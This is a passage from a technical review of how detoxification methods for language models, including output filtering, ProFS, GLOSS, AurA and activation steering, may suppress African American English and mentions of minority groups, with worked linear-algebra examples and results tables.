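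These figures suggest that once most of the abuse has gone, the remaining high scores come increasingly from harmless text, so reducing the score further mostly penalises text that the classifier wrongly scores as toxic. Human ratings support this. With the strongest combinations of detoxification techniques, raters judged most of the outputs that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless.

### How a small rise in loss can hide a large bias

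A detoxified model whose loss barely rises may still avoid a group almost completely. Welbl and colleagues proved this for output filtering. Suppose a filter rejects documents and makes the model try again until it accepts one. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model writes document x, c(x) the chance that the filter accepts it, and Z the share of all documents that the filter accepts. The probability of getting x from the filtered model is then

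p_new(x) = p(x) c(x) / Z

Z is at most 1, so p_new(x) is at least p(x) c(x). If the filter accepts every document with a probability of at least ε, then p_new(x) is at least ε p(x). Taking logarithms and dividing by n, the number of tokens, shows that the loss per token rises by at most −ln(ε)/n.

A filter that accepts text about women only once in 100 million attempts (ε = 10⁻⁸) would raise the per-token loss on a 100-token document by at most 18.4/100, or about 0.18, which increases perplexity by about 20%. On a 1,000-token document, perplexity would rise by at most 2%. Yet the filtered model would almost never write about women when it could write about something else. The increase in loss is small because the filter lowers the probability of the document as a whole, and the calculation spreads that one reduction over all the tokens.

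The proof covers only filters that act on finished text, but Welbl and colleagues advise the same caution with PPLM and filtered training data. A large increase in loss for one group, like those Xu and colleagues measured, is evidence of bias. A developer cannot rebut this evidence by citing a small increase in another model, because a small increase is only weak evidence that there is no bias.

### How far the evidence reaches

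Xu and colleagues concede that part of the damage comes from a change of genre. They trained their techniques on comments and tested them on tweets, which probably explains some of the 2.1-fold increase on harmless WAE tweets. It might also explain some of the extra damage to AAE, if AAE tweets differ more from online comments than WAE tweets do. All four techniques used the same comments and the same labels, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of genre from the effect of the labels. Training DAPT on a random sample of comments, both toxic and non-toxic, would have shown how much damage the change of genre causes by itself. But genre cannot be the whole explanation, because Welbl and colleagues used no comments to train their filtered models and still found uneven damage on sentences from Wikipedia.

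The filters in their own experiment were unusually strict, which is a different weakness. They note that moderators should use thresholds of about 0.7 to 0.9, but with a threshold of 0.05 they discarded 78% of the documents. The resulting model predicted text about as badly as an unfiltered model a third of its size.

A normal threshold may do much less harm. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to web pages and counted how many mentions of real people each one removed. At a threshold of 0.8, Perspective removed 0.11% of mentions of Western men and 0.13% of mentions of Western women. For people from post-colonial countries or minorities, it removed 0.11% of mentions of both men and women. A simpler classifier trained on Jigsaw data removed 0.3% of mentions of Western men and 0.9% of mentions of Western women. Sexual content may explain part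 of that difference, since the Western women whose mentions the filters removed most were pornographic actors. The study counted only people with a Wikidata entry, so it did not measure the effect on dialect or on everyday mentions of gay people or Muslims.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Caricatures* that 13 of 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity or quality were more likely to remove AAE documents than WAE ones. But they identified AAE with Blodgett's statistical model, which is unreliable on web pages. Three native speakers read a sample of C4 documents that the model had rated at least 80% likely to be AAE, and found features of the dialect in fewer than a third. Many of the documents were lists of search terms or rappers' names.

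The models in the two 2021 studies are also small and old by current standards, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison by dialect and identity term on a model from 2024 or later. *Leashing the Inner Demons* (2022), by a different team, Xu, He and colleagues, found a similar result for how often outputs mention minority groups. Outputs mentioned these groups less often with PPLM than with the team's own technique, but the study used GPT-2 Large, which is from the same generation as the 2021 models. *CFL* (2023) says that many detoxification methods create bias against protected groups, but it cites Welbl and colleagues for this, so the statement is not new evidence.

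Tests on newer models have mostly not measured whether detoxification removes minority speech. *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation* (2024) reports toxicity scores for text about 13 groups after detoxifying Mistral-7B. Scores fell from 0.384 to 0.039 for text about Black people and from 0.293 to 0.035 for text about LGBTQ people. A model could achieve such scores by writing about these groups respectfully or by changing the subject, and the published examples include both. In one, a statement of hatred for Mexicans became a vague remark about whether one may call someone short. In another, an insult to Mexico became a sentence that still discussed the country. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) tests an edit to a subspace, which is closer to projection, and reports 38% less toxicity in Mistral-7B with a moderate increase in perplexity. It reports only overall perplexity, which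 can hide much larger increases for a rare dialect.

Newer training methods may have a related problem. Developers now commonly use reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers during training. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the study *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate on AAE-aligned text and often preferred mainstream English. This finding supports the claim that biased judgements pass into models, but it is little evidence of how an edit to activations would behave.

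Most of the evidence concerns techniques that do not edit representations directly. Welbl and colleagues ran PPLM but did not report its effect on different groups, so the PPLM results from Xu and colleagues are the most relevant measurement. The two studies also differ on how much PPLM harms writing in general. Welbl and colleagues' raters found its text as grammatical and comprehensible as the original model's, and slightly more consistent with the prompt. But the team had discarded PPLM's most repetitive outputs before the rating, and the published ratings do not separate the dialects.

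Welbl and colleagues also gave models tweets in AAE and WAE as prompts and measured the toxicity of the continuations. With the most heavily filtered model, Perspective rated at least one of 25 continuations as toxic for 22% of AAE prompts and 14% of WAE prompts. Human raters found no such gap. Their average toxicity scores were 0.02 after AAE prompts and 0.04 after WAE prompts, a difference well within the margin of error for 100 samples each. Detoxification therefore seems to protect users of both dialects from abuse about equally. That may not weaken the case that it removes minority speech, because toxicity scores don't measure whether the continuations were any good. A model that gave a polite but irrelevant answer to every AAE prompt would also get a low score.

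### What speakers stand to lose

Xu and colleagues describe the consequences as representational harms, meaning harms to how a group is portrayed or recognised. If a model handles AAE badly, its speakers must switch to WAE to get useful answers. Having to switch is inconvenient and implies that their own way of speaking does not belong, which may discourage some of them from using the technology. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) raises a similar concern about minoritized varieties of English in general. It found that ChatGPT reproduced the distinctive features of these varieties less than those of standard American or British English. The study did not test detoxification, so it cannot show whether detoxification caused the difference.

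The other harm is that some identities become unmentionable. Xu and colleagues give the example of Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam. They argue that such silence can make people ashamed of their identity and reinforce the stigma around it, with lasting effects on health. Their experiments support the premise that detoxified models handle identity terms worse, but they did not measure the effects on people.

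Losing dialect is not always clearly harmful. Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots that wrote mainstream English. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2024) warns that a model fluent in a minority dialect could help outsiders pose as members of the community. It also warns that suppressing such dialects continues a long history of erasing them. Many AAE speakers may therefore want a model that understands their dialect without imitating it. Editing the model's weights cannot easily provide this, because the model uses the same weights to process a prompt and to write the reply.

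## The case that projection can remove abuse and leave the rest

Xu and colleagues argue that every detoxification technique harms minority speech because it learns the errors in its labels. Researchers who work on projection give a reason to expect less damage. They claim that a language model represents toxicity in a small number of directions that carry little else. If so, deleting those directions should stop the abuse and leave almost everything else unchanged. They developed this argument mostly to explain how an edit can spare a model's general abilities, but it would also apply to dialect and identity terms.

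### A toxic subspace in BERT

Wang and colleagues made an early version of this claim in 2021 about BERT, a language model that researchers mainly use to analyse text rather than write it. They needed pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences with the same content. To make them, they tried blanking out each word of a toxic comment in turn and kept the change that lowered a classifier's toxicity score the most, repeating this until the score fell below 0.25. For example, "You're a complete idiot if that's what you think" lost only the word "idiot".

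A biased classifier might also have led the team to blank out words such as "gay", and the difference between the two sentences would then have included the mention of a minority group. To avoid this, they used the classifier that Dixon and colleagues had trained with extra harmless passages about minority groups.

They then ran both versions of each sentence through BERT, subtracted one vector from the other, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Seven directions were enough, and adding more made little difference.

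To test the subspace, they trained a simple classifier on BERT's sentence vectors. Out of 1,000 toxic and 1,000 harmless texts from Civil Comments, it flagged 834 of the toxic ones and 300 of the harmless ones. After they projected out the subspace, it flagged none of them. A subspace derived from Wikipedia comments worked almost as well on Civil Comments, where the classifier flagged only three toxic texts. One derived from RealToxicityPrompts transferred less well to Wikipedia comments, where the classifier still flagged 170 of 1,000 toxic texts. The transfer suggests that the subspace reflects something the three collections share, though Jigsaw's raters or Perspective API supplied the labels for all of them.

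The result shows that the edit deleted the information the classifier relied on, but not that it left everything else intact. The team measured the cosine similarity between the original and edited vectors, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the tests across collections, it ranged from about 0.68 to 0.81 and was almost the same for toxic sentences as for all sentences. An edit that removed only toxicity should have changed the toxic sentences more than the harmless ones. The team chose not to generate text, so the experiment can't show what a language model would write after such an edit.

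### Toxic vectors in GPT-2

Lee and colleagues took the idea to a model that does write text. Each layer of GPT-2 includes a feed-forward block, also called an MLP, which holds the stored vectors that the team searched for toxic directions. The block adds a weighted sum of these vectors to the activation:

m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m₄₀₉₆v₄₀₉₆

The vectors v are fixed, and the coefficients m depend on the text so far. To find out what a stored vector does, the team calculated its dot product with GPT-2's vector for each word in the vocabulary. A high product means that adding the stored vector makes the word more likely.

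Several of the vectors in GPT-2 closest to the direction of a toxicity probe promote words with a clear theme. One in layer 19 promotes swear words along with "garbage" and "trash". Another, in layer 12, promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". GPT-2 therefore seems to represent different kinds of toxicity separately, including some that involve no swearing.

Subtracting only the layer-19 vector while GPT-2 generated text lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 and raised perplexity from 21.7 to 23.30. The edit changed GPT-2's most likely next word after "You are such a piece of" from a swear word to "work". After "Holy", the edited model wrote "Cow". Supporters of projection hope for changes like these, which replace the offensive word and keep the rest of the sentence.

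The same study gave a reason to edit a model's weights instead of training it to behave better. The copy of GPT-2 that Lee and colleagues fine-tuned on their pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO) had an even lower toxicity score of 0.208, but its toxic vectors had barely changed. It had only become less likely to activate them, and the team could make it toxic again by reactivating them. Projection is meant to remove the ability to produce abuse, which would leave less to reactivate.

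### How ProFS finds a toxic subspace

ProFS, the method of Uppaal and colleagues, works out the argument for selective removal in the most detail. It starts with N matched pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts. At each layer to be edited, it represents every text by one vector. The toxic vectors become the rows of a table X⁺ and their non-toxic partners the rows of a table X⁻. The first step is to subtract:

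T₀ = X⁺ − X⁻

The second step, centring, protects a direction that the model needs. Let μ be the average of the non-toxic vectors. When Uppaal and colleagues checked which words μ promotes, they found commas and words such as "the" and "and". ProFS therefore removes the part of each difference that lies along μ, so that the later edit will leave this direction alone:

T = T₀(I − μμᵀ/‖μ‖²)

Next, ProFS applies singular value decomposition to T. This finds the direction along which the differences are largest overall, then the largest one at right angles to the first, and so on. ProFS keeps the top k directions, v₁ to v_k, and treats their span as the toxic subspace. It then replaces W, the matrix that holds the feed-forward block's stored vectors, with (I − P)W, where

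P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + v_kv_kᵀ

Uppaal and colleagues explain why this should find toxicity and not topic with a factor model, which describes each activation as a sum of parts. For a toxic text and its non-toxic partner, in slightly simplified notation, the model is

x⁺ = a⁺μ + Bf + Cg + u⁺

x⁻ = a⁻μ + Cg + u⁻

The first term, a⁺μ or a⁻μ, comes from the common words. Bf is the toxicity, a mix of a few toxic directions (the columns of B) in amounts given by f. Cg is the topic and other context, which both texts share, and u⁺ and u⁻ are noise. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels Cg, and centring removes what is left of μ, leaving only toxicity and noise.

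For example, suppose activations had three entries, for common words, toxicity and topic. A toxic text about football might be (5, 3, 2) and its partner (4, 0, 2). Their difference is (1, 3, 0), which centring turns into (0, 3, 0). A pair about opera, (6, 2, −4) and (6, 0, −4), gives (0, 2, 0). Both results point along the toxicity axis, even though the topics are very different.

The toxic directions recur across pairs while the noise varies, so the decomposition should pick them out given enough pairs. Uppaal and colleagues support this with a known mathematical result that the gap between the estimated subspace and the true one is at most a constant times the ratio of the size of the noise to the strength of the weakest toxic direction. This ratio should shrink as the number of pairs grows.

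The factor model also implies that projection could leave minority language intact. ProFS compares each text only with its partner, so if both are in AAE, or both mention gay people, that feature belongs to Cg and cancels. This holds however often such texts are abusive in the data as a whole. The features don't cancel when a classifier is trained on unpaired toxic and non-toxic comments.

The protection this gives depends on how closely the pairs match, and the pairs that Uppaal and colleagues used often don't match well. Lee and colleagues made each pair by continuing the same Wikipedia sentence twice, and the two continuations can end up on different topics. In one pair, the non-toxic text is about netball associations adopting a policy on investigations, while the supposedly toxic text is about the same associations cancelling a tournament and contains no abuse. In the example above,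 if the toxic opera text had moved to another topic and become (6, 2, −1), the difference would have been (0, 2, 3), which is more topic than toxicity.

The directions that ProFS finds also suggest that the topic doesn't cancel completely. In layer 14 of GPT-2, the first two promote swear words and insults, but the third promotes words such as "disclaimer" and "Opinion", and the fourth "nation" and "globalization". The choice of k, the number of directions to remove, therefore matters, and Uppaal and colleagues warn that a poor choice can badly damage abilities that the developer wants to keep. For GPT-2, they estimated statistically how many directions stand out from the noise, refined the estimate by testing, and settled on two.

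### What ProFS removed and what it left

With 500 pairs and k = 2, ProFS reduced GPT-2 medium's average toxicity from 48.00% to 26.83% on the hardest prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 29.70 to 32.50. With 2,000 pairs, DPO reduced toxicity only to 36.36% but barely changed perplexity (29.86). With just 50 pairs, ProFS still reduced toxicity to 30.64%.

Centring was essential. Without it, toxicity fell to 9.91%, but perplexity rose to 94.89 and the output was often nonsense. The centred model continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", while the uncentred one continued it with "urchin" and an invented Latin name. The toxic and non-toxic texts evidently differed in more than toxicity, and without centring ProFS would have deleted that difference too. But centring protects only the direction of the common words, so ProFS relies on the pairs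 and the choice of k to preserve every other harmless feature.

The results above came from editing layers 15 to 24. Editing layers 1 to 10 instead raised toxicity to 74.63%. Uppaal and colleagues attribute the difference to early layers processing basic features of language and later layers processing its meaning.

ProFS harms fluency less than DExperts, which, like GeDi, uses smaller language models to change the probability of each next token. DExperts reduced toxicity to 13.87%, about half the level with ProFS. But the perplexity of the generated text, measured with a larger version of GPT-2, rose from 18.51 to 26.43 with DExperts and only to 19.03 with ProFS.

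For larger models, Uppaal and colleagues also ran seven standard tests of reading comprehension, common sense and school science. The table shows the average score in per cent.

| Model | Unedited | DPO | ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 64.23 | 65.32 | 63.59 |
| Mistral-SFT 7B | 63.59 | 63.66 | 63.23 |
| OPT 6.7B | 51.57 | 51.55 | 51.80 |
| GPT-J 6B | 51.92 | 52.46 | 52.48 |

ProFS changed each average by less than one point. The largest drop on a single test was three points, for Mistral 7B on common-sense reasoning. The results support the claim that the edit is narrow, at least for the abilities tested, which do not include writing in a dialect or about minority groups.

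Uppaal and colleagues also asked whether ProFS deletes whole concepts, leaving a model unable to discuss them harmlessly. They gave an edited Mistral 7B two prompts that contained offensive words but had no malicious purpose. One asked for the history of the f-word, which the model supplied. The other asked for an educational text on why certain words, including the n-word, can be harmful. The model explained that a Black person might feel offended because people often use the n-word as a slur. This is the most direct evidence that an edited model can still handle sensitive subjects, but it consists of two examples, and both ask the model to explain offensive words rather than use them. Neither shows whether the model could still write dialogue in which Black friends use the casual variant of the n-word. The paper cites the study by Xu and colleagues, but for its finding that detoxification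 can reduce fluency.

### Robustness to wrong labels

People often disagree about what is toxic, so a method that tolerates labelling errors would be valuable. Uppaal and colleagues tested ProFS for this on GPT-2 by swapping the labels in some of the 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic text. With half of the pairs swapped, ProFS reduced toxicity to 28.15%, compared with 26.83% when all the labels were correct. DPO, trained on the same pairs, ended at 51.40%, which is higher than the unedited model's score.

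Swapping the labels of a pair reverses the subtraction, so the difference t becomes −t. The directions that ProFS finds depend only on the sum of the products ttᵀ over all pairs, and (−t)(−t)ᵀ equals ttᵀ. Because t and −t lie along the same line, and projection removes the whole line, even swapping every label would make almost no difference. The results still vary slightly when labels are swapped, probably because μ is the average of whichever texts have the non-toxic label.

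ProFS effectively doesn't need a label for which text in a pair is toxic, as long as toxicity is the main difference between them. Uppaal and colleagues present this as a strength for tasks where opinions vary. They tested it by randomly swapping texts within pairs, which leaves open whether the result extends to raters who consistently mistake one group's speech for abuse.

### GLOSS and the search for a single subspace

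Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, agree that toxicity lies in a subspace but argue that earlier methods identify it badly. When they switched off the 500 most toxic individual vectors, the toxicity score fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B. This is probably because the coefficients in the feed-forward block can be negative. A vector that promotes harmless words may promote swear words when its coefficient is negative, so the model can rebuild a toxic direction from vectors that seem harmless. Projection prevents this within the edited blocks by removing the toxic component from every stored vector, so that no combination of the edited vectors can restore it.

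One objection to ProFS is that it looks for a toxic subspace separately in each layer, even though some layers contribute little to toxicity. In those layers, the differences between toxic and non-toxic texts are mostly noise. In Qwen3-0.6B, the strongest direction in layer 21 promoted swear words, but the strongest in layer 27 promoted "Conference", "Broadcasting" and "Historic". If ProFS were applied to layer 27, it would delete that direction as toxic.

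Duan and colleagues then took a toxic direction from a middle layer, magnified it greatly, and added it to average activations from the first and last layers. In both layers, the activations went from promoting harmless words to promoting swear words. They concluded that the layers share a set of toxic directions, so a developer could look for them once for the whole model.

Their method, GLOSS, begins in the same way as ProFS. In each layer, it subtracts, centres and decomposes the differences between matched pairs, and keeps the top few directions as candidates. It then scores each candidate v by checking the m words that v promotes most against a list of bad words:

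score(v) = (number of those m words on the list) / m

GLOSS keeps the candidate directions whose score exceeds the average by a chosen number of standard deviations. If the average and standard deviation are both 0.1, a cut-off of two standard deviations gives a threshold of 0.3. With m = 10, a direction would need at least four listed words among its top ten. The list therefore determines which directions GLOSS keeps, although Duan and colleagues point out that a developer could replace the list with a classifier or another signal of toxicity.

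Finally, GLOSS uses principal component analysis to combine the surviving directions into one subspace, and projects that subspace out of the feed-forward weights in every layer it edits. The subspace takes up less than 0.5% of the dimensions in all six models tested. In Qwen3-8B, for example, it has 8 dimensions out of 4,096. Its strongest directions mainly promote swear words and sexual terms.

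The next table compares GLOSS with ProFS on four models. Both methods used 500 pairs. Toxicity is the average Detoxify score of the first ten tokens each model generates after the hardest prompts in RealToxicityPrompts.

| Model | Toxicity: unedited | ProFS | GLOSS | Perplexity: unedited | ProFS | GLOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 | 0.317 | 0.253 | 10.60 | 12.47 | 11.38 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 | 0.227 | 0.214 | 9.67 | 10.75 | 10.14 |
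| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.427 | 0.296 | 0.245 | 9.71 | 11.59 | 11.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.424 | 0.231 | 0.228 | 15.76 | 18.76 | 17.37 |

GLOSS did better than ProFS on both measures in all four models, though the difference in toxicity for Gemma is tiny. Without the step that ranks candidate directions against a bad-word list, GLOSS did worse on Qwen3-8B. Toxicity rose from 0.253 to 0.298, and perplexity rose from 11.38 to 15.24. The unranked candidates therefore included directions that the model relies on for ordinary text, and checking them against the list screened out many of those.

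The team also projected out random subspaces of the same size. Toxicity in Qwen3-8B hardly changed (0.462), so the reduction comes from the particular directions that GLOSS selects. Perplexity rose to 13.83, more than with GLOSS. The same was true of the other three models in the table, though the difference was small for Qwen3-14B and Gemma. Toxic directions thus seem to matter less than random ones for predicting Wikipedia text. This is some of the best evidence that a toxic subspace carries little else, but it only covers encyclopedic prose.

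Having the model check its own answers and rewrite or withhold the harmful ones is a much simpler method, and it did about as well on Qwen3-8B. Toxicity fell to 0.243 and perplexity stayed about the same. Duan and colleagues argue that such methods leave the source of the toxicity in place and are vulnerable to adversarial prompts. They report that GLOSS kept toxicity low in three Qwen3 models under two automated attacks designed to provoke harmful output.

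Some of the published GLOSS examples raise doubts about how selective the edit is. One prompt begins a woman's account of a man who "shoved his hand" somewhere. Most of the unedited models continued with a sexual assault. After GLOSS, five of the six models had the man reaching for her wallet, phone or purse. Detoxify gave the unedited accounts toxicity scores of about 0.9 or more, although reporting an assault is not abusive. The edited sentences are mostly fluent, but they no longer describe the same crime. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

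### Damping and shifting instead of removing

Steering methods change activations without removing a direction completely. AurA, introduced by Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, works on individual neurons, each of which produces one of the numbers that a layer computes. The team ran each model on 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences from the Jigsaw data and measured how well each neuron could serve as a toxicity detector. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random toxic sentence produces a higher value in the neuron than a random non-toxic one. A useless detector scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. AurA multiplies the output of every neuron that scores above 0.5 by

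1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5)

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.75 keeps half of its output, and one that detects toxicity perfectly keeps none. This method reduced Mistral-7B's toxicity score from 0.380 to 0.173 and raised its perplexity from 6.24 to 6.96.

Suau and colleagues chose damping because switching neurons off completely can break a model. In MPT-7B, setting more than 2,000 neurons to zero increased both perplexity and toxicity, whereas halving the output of about 4,000 still gave good results. They suggest that a damped neuron still passes on information about the context. But in Mistral-7B, zeroing a selected set of neurons gave lower toxicity (0.103) and slightly lower perplexity (6.78) than AurA. However, the right number of neurons to zero differs from model to model, and a developer has to find it by trial and error.

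*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) showed that zeroing, damping and shifting are special cases of one formula, which replaces a neuron's value a with ωa + β. Zeroing sets ω to 0, damping uses an ω between 0 and 1 with no β, and shifting keeps ω at 1 and adds a constant β. The paper's method, Linear-AcT, fits ω and β so that the values from toxic texts end up distributed like those from non-toxic texts.

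Suppose a neuron's values are 2, 4 and 6 on toxic texts and 0, 1 and 2 on non-toxic ones. Shifting by the difference in averages subtracts 3 and gives −1, 1 and 3, two of which lie outside the range of the non-toxic values. Linear-AcT finds ω = 0.5 and β = −1, which gives exactly 0, 1 and 2. A model may behave unpredictably when its activations leave their usual range, so this should do less damage. A setting λ between 0 and 1 controls the strength by mixing the old and new values:

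(1 − λ)a + λ(ωa + β)

Damping and shifting preserve differences between activations that projection erases. For example, two texts might have identical activations except that one extends 3 units along the toxic direction and the other 1 unit. Projection reduces both to 0, which makes the activations identical. Halving gives 1.5 and 0.5, and shifting by 2 gives 1 and −1, so later layers can still distinguish the texts. If the direction also carries harmless information, such as whether a speaker is using AAE, the model may still be able to use it after damping or shifting. However, a fixed shift also moves activations that had no toxic component.

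ProFS and GLOSS remove less than this example implies, because they edit only the feed-forward weights in some of the layers. The attention components, which carry information between tokens, can still write along the toxic direction, and so can the unedited layers. Anything they add along it stays in the activations.

The strongest recent steering results come from PID-AcT, a method by Nguyen and colleagues that borrows from the controllers engineers use to hold a machine at a set temperature or speed. Let r(k) be the difference at layer k between the average non-toxic and the average toxic activation. Ordinary steering adds a multiple of r(k). PID-AcT adds

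K_p r(k) + K_i [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k−1)]

where the three constants K set the weight of each term. The second term accumulates the differences that remained in earlier layers, and so corrects a persistent error that simple steering leaves behind. The third responds to how fast the difference is changing and keeps the correction from overshooting.

Nguyen and colleagues compared several steering methods on 1,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They reported the percentage of outputs that a classifier labeled toxic, and perplexity on Wikipedia text. For both AcT methods, they calculated the change layer by layer, accounting for the changes already made in earlier layers.

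| Method | Gemma2-2B: toxic outputs | Perplexity | Llama3-8B: toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.17% | 13.98 | 5.80% | 9.06 |
| AurA | 2.12% | 14.18 | 1.90% | 9.52 |
| Linear-AcT | 1.00% | 14.98 | 1.68% | 9.48 |
| PID-AcT | 0.51% | 15.22 | 0.72% | 9.56 |

PID-AcT cut the share of toxic outputs by a factor of about eight in both Gemma and Llama. The reduction was smaller when another language model judged the outputs, from 13.42% to 2.90% for Gemma and from 15.00% to 4.36% for Llama. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 53.1 to 51.3 for Gemma and from 65.3 to 64.5 for Llama. The ProFS and GLOSS papers used only the hardest prompts and reported average scores, so their numbers can't be compared with these to tell whether steering or projection removes more abuse for the same loss of ability.

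## Whether a classifier's bias enters the direction that is removed

Every method that edits a model's activations or weights starts from texts that a person or program has sorted into toxic and non-toxic. The method has no separate definition of toxicity, so it looks for whatever distinguishes the two groups. Suau and colleagues expect AurA to work on any concept that a set of sentences can represent, and they warn that it could lead to censorship tools. Whether an edit also suppresses dialect or mentions of minority groups therefore depends on who or what sorted the texts and what else differs between the two groups.

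### Who decided which texts were toxic

The table traces the labels behind five methods.

| Method | Texts it compares | Who or what decided which were toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting a probe's direction | Jigsaw comments | Jigsaw's raters |
| ProFS | Pairs of GPT-2 continuations | The way the texts were made: PPLM wrote the toxic half, guided by a probe trained on Jigsaw data |
| GLOSS | 500 pairs, following ProFS | The makers of the pairs, then a list of bad words |
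| AurA | 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic Jigsaw sentences | Jigsaw's raters |
| Linear-AcT | Any two sets of sentences | Whoever supplies the sets |

None of these methods has to call Perspective API to find its directions, but most inherit its labelling scheme through the Jigsaw data. Lee and colleagues used Perspective only to grade their model's output. Suau and colleagues graded with an open classifier instead, partly because Google might discontinue Perspective. The two classifiers agreed fairly well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Perspective's closure will therefore not change what these methods remove, and switching to a different grader changes only the reported score.

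AurA reduced toxicity under most prompts designed to provoke abuse, but failed under some that mostly told the model to be "unethical" and "foolish". Suau and colleagues suggest that Jigsaw's toxic sentences do not necessarily capture those concepts. If gaps in the labeled data limit what an edit removes, then non-toxic text wrongly labeled as toxic may also lead the edit to suppress harmless language.

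GPT-2 wrote both halves of each ProFS pair, although Uppaal and colleagues write that the non-toxic texts come from Wikipedia articles. The toxic half is labelled toxic because the probe was steering GPT-2 toward toxic text, and Lee and colleagues describe no step in which a person or classifier checked the result. Uppaal and colleagues concede that some of the texts labelled toxic are not entirely toxic.

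A biased probe could therefore put extra mentions of a group into the toxic half of the pairs, as well as mislabel existing texts. In one published pair, the non-toxic text describes an advertisement featuring Donald Trump Jr. In the toxic text, the advertisement features the rapper Snoop Dogg, and a crude sexual joke follows. One pair cannot establish a pattern, but Lee and colleagues released all 24,576, so anyone could count how often each half mentions a minority group. Uppaal and colleagues do not report such a count.

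### A worked example

Suppose ProFS is applied to pairs with such an imbalance. Let a and g be perpendicular unit vectors representing abuse and a mention of the group. In every pair, only the toxic text contains abuse, and in 30% of the pairs, only the toxic text mentions the group. Subtracting the partner's representation from the toxic text's then gives a in 70% of the pairs and a + g in the other 30%.

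ProFS finds its directions from the average of the products ttᵀ, where t is the difference within a pair. Here that average is

M = 0.7 aaᵀ + 0.3 (a + g)(a + g)ᵀ

With abuse as the first coordinate and the group mention as the second, M is

[[1, 0.3], [0.3, 0.3]]

The first direction that ProFS removes is the top eigenvector of M, (0.938, 0.347), along which the squared differences are largest on average. The squared differences average 1.11 along this direction, compared with 1 along pure abuse, so tilting towards the group mention captures more of the difference.

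A harmless mention whose activation is simply g, or (0, 1), becomes (−0.325, 0.880) when the first direction is projected out. It loses 12% of its squared length (0.347²) and gains a component pointing away from abuse. Abuse, (1, 0), keeps 12% of its squared length, so the edit is also slightly worse at removing abuse. If ProFS removes two directions instead of one, it removes the whole plane containing a and g, which includes the harmless mention's entire activation.

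The squared length that a harmless mention of the group loses grows quickly with the imbalance. With one direction removed, the loss is about 1% if the mention accompanies abuse in 10% of the pairs, 28% if it does in half of them, and 50% if it does in all of them. The loss also depends on how strongly a mention affects the activations. If a mention moves them twice as far as abuse does, an imbalance of 30% is enough for the first direction to reflect the group more than the abuse, and a harmless mention loses 58% of its squared length.

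Suppose instead that the mention still appears in only one text of the pair in 30% of cases, but equally often in the toxic and the non-toxic text. The differences are then a + g in 15% of pairs, a − g in another 15%, and a in the rest. The off-diagonal entries of M cancel:

[[1, 0], [0, 0.3]]

The first direction now represents only abuse, so removing it leaves the group mention intact. But the second direction represents only the group mention, so removing two directions still deletes it. The mention is completely protected from removal only when it appears in both texts or in neither, because it then cancels before ProFS computes the directions.

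Difference in means is a simpler method that many steering techniques use. With the one-sided imbalance, it gives the direction (0.958, 0.287), and projecting that out removes 8% of a harmless mention's squared length. With the balanced version, the mentions cancel in the means, so the projection leaves them unchanged. ProFS, by contrast, squares the differences, so a feature that varies between the two texts can get its own direction even if it is no more common in the toxic ones.

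The number of directions therefore matters, and Uppaal and colleagues removed ten from each of their larger models. Their first estimate, from a statistical tool, was most often two or three per layer, and occasionally four or five. They acknowledge that the tool is not directly suited to measuring the size of a toxic subspace. It estimates how many patterns stand out from the noise, and a recurring difference in who the texts are about would count as one.

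The example leaves out noise, topics that vary from pair to pair, and centring. Noise and varying topics could take up some of the top two or ten directions and push the group mention out of them. Centring would probably not help, because it protects only the direction of the common words. The percentages also describe vectors, not behaviour. Losing 12% of the squared length might have no visible effect on what the model writes, or it might change the most likely next word.

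The example also simplifies in ProFS's favour by putting the directions for abuse and group mentions at right angles, as Duan and colleagues do for toxicity and context in the theory behind GLOSS. A language model trained on web pages where people often abuse a group may represent the two with overlapping directions. If the directions had a cosine similarity of 0.3, removing the pure abuse direction would also remove 9% of the squared length of every group mention, even with perfectly matched pairs. That bias would come from the language model's training data, so better toxicity labels would not remove it.

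### Wrong labels and biased pairs

In the same example, swapping the labels in a pair leaves ttᵀ unchanged, so the direction is still (0.938, 0.347) after any number of swaps. This protects ProFS from swapped labels, but it also preserves the group's share of the direction.

Collecting more pairs would not help either. It would average out random noise, but if a group mention accompanies abuse in 30% of pairs, it would still do so in a larger sample. The factor model behind ProFS treats anything that consistently differs between the two texts as toxicity. Uppaal and colleagues also found that different samples of pairs produce nearly the same subspace. This is good evidence against random error, but it doesn't rule out a systematic difference, which would be just as stable across samples.

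Raters who mistake a dialect for abuse cause a different problem. Suppose a developer builds pairs from tweets, and in 20% of them the "toxic" text is a harmless tweet in AAE while its partner says the same thing in WAE. Those pairs differ only in dialect. If the remaining 80% differ only in abuse, M is

[[0.8, 0], [0, 0.2]]

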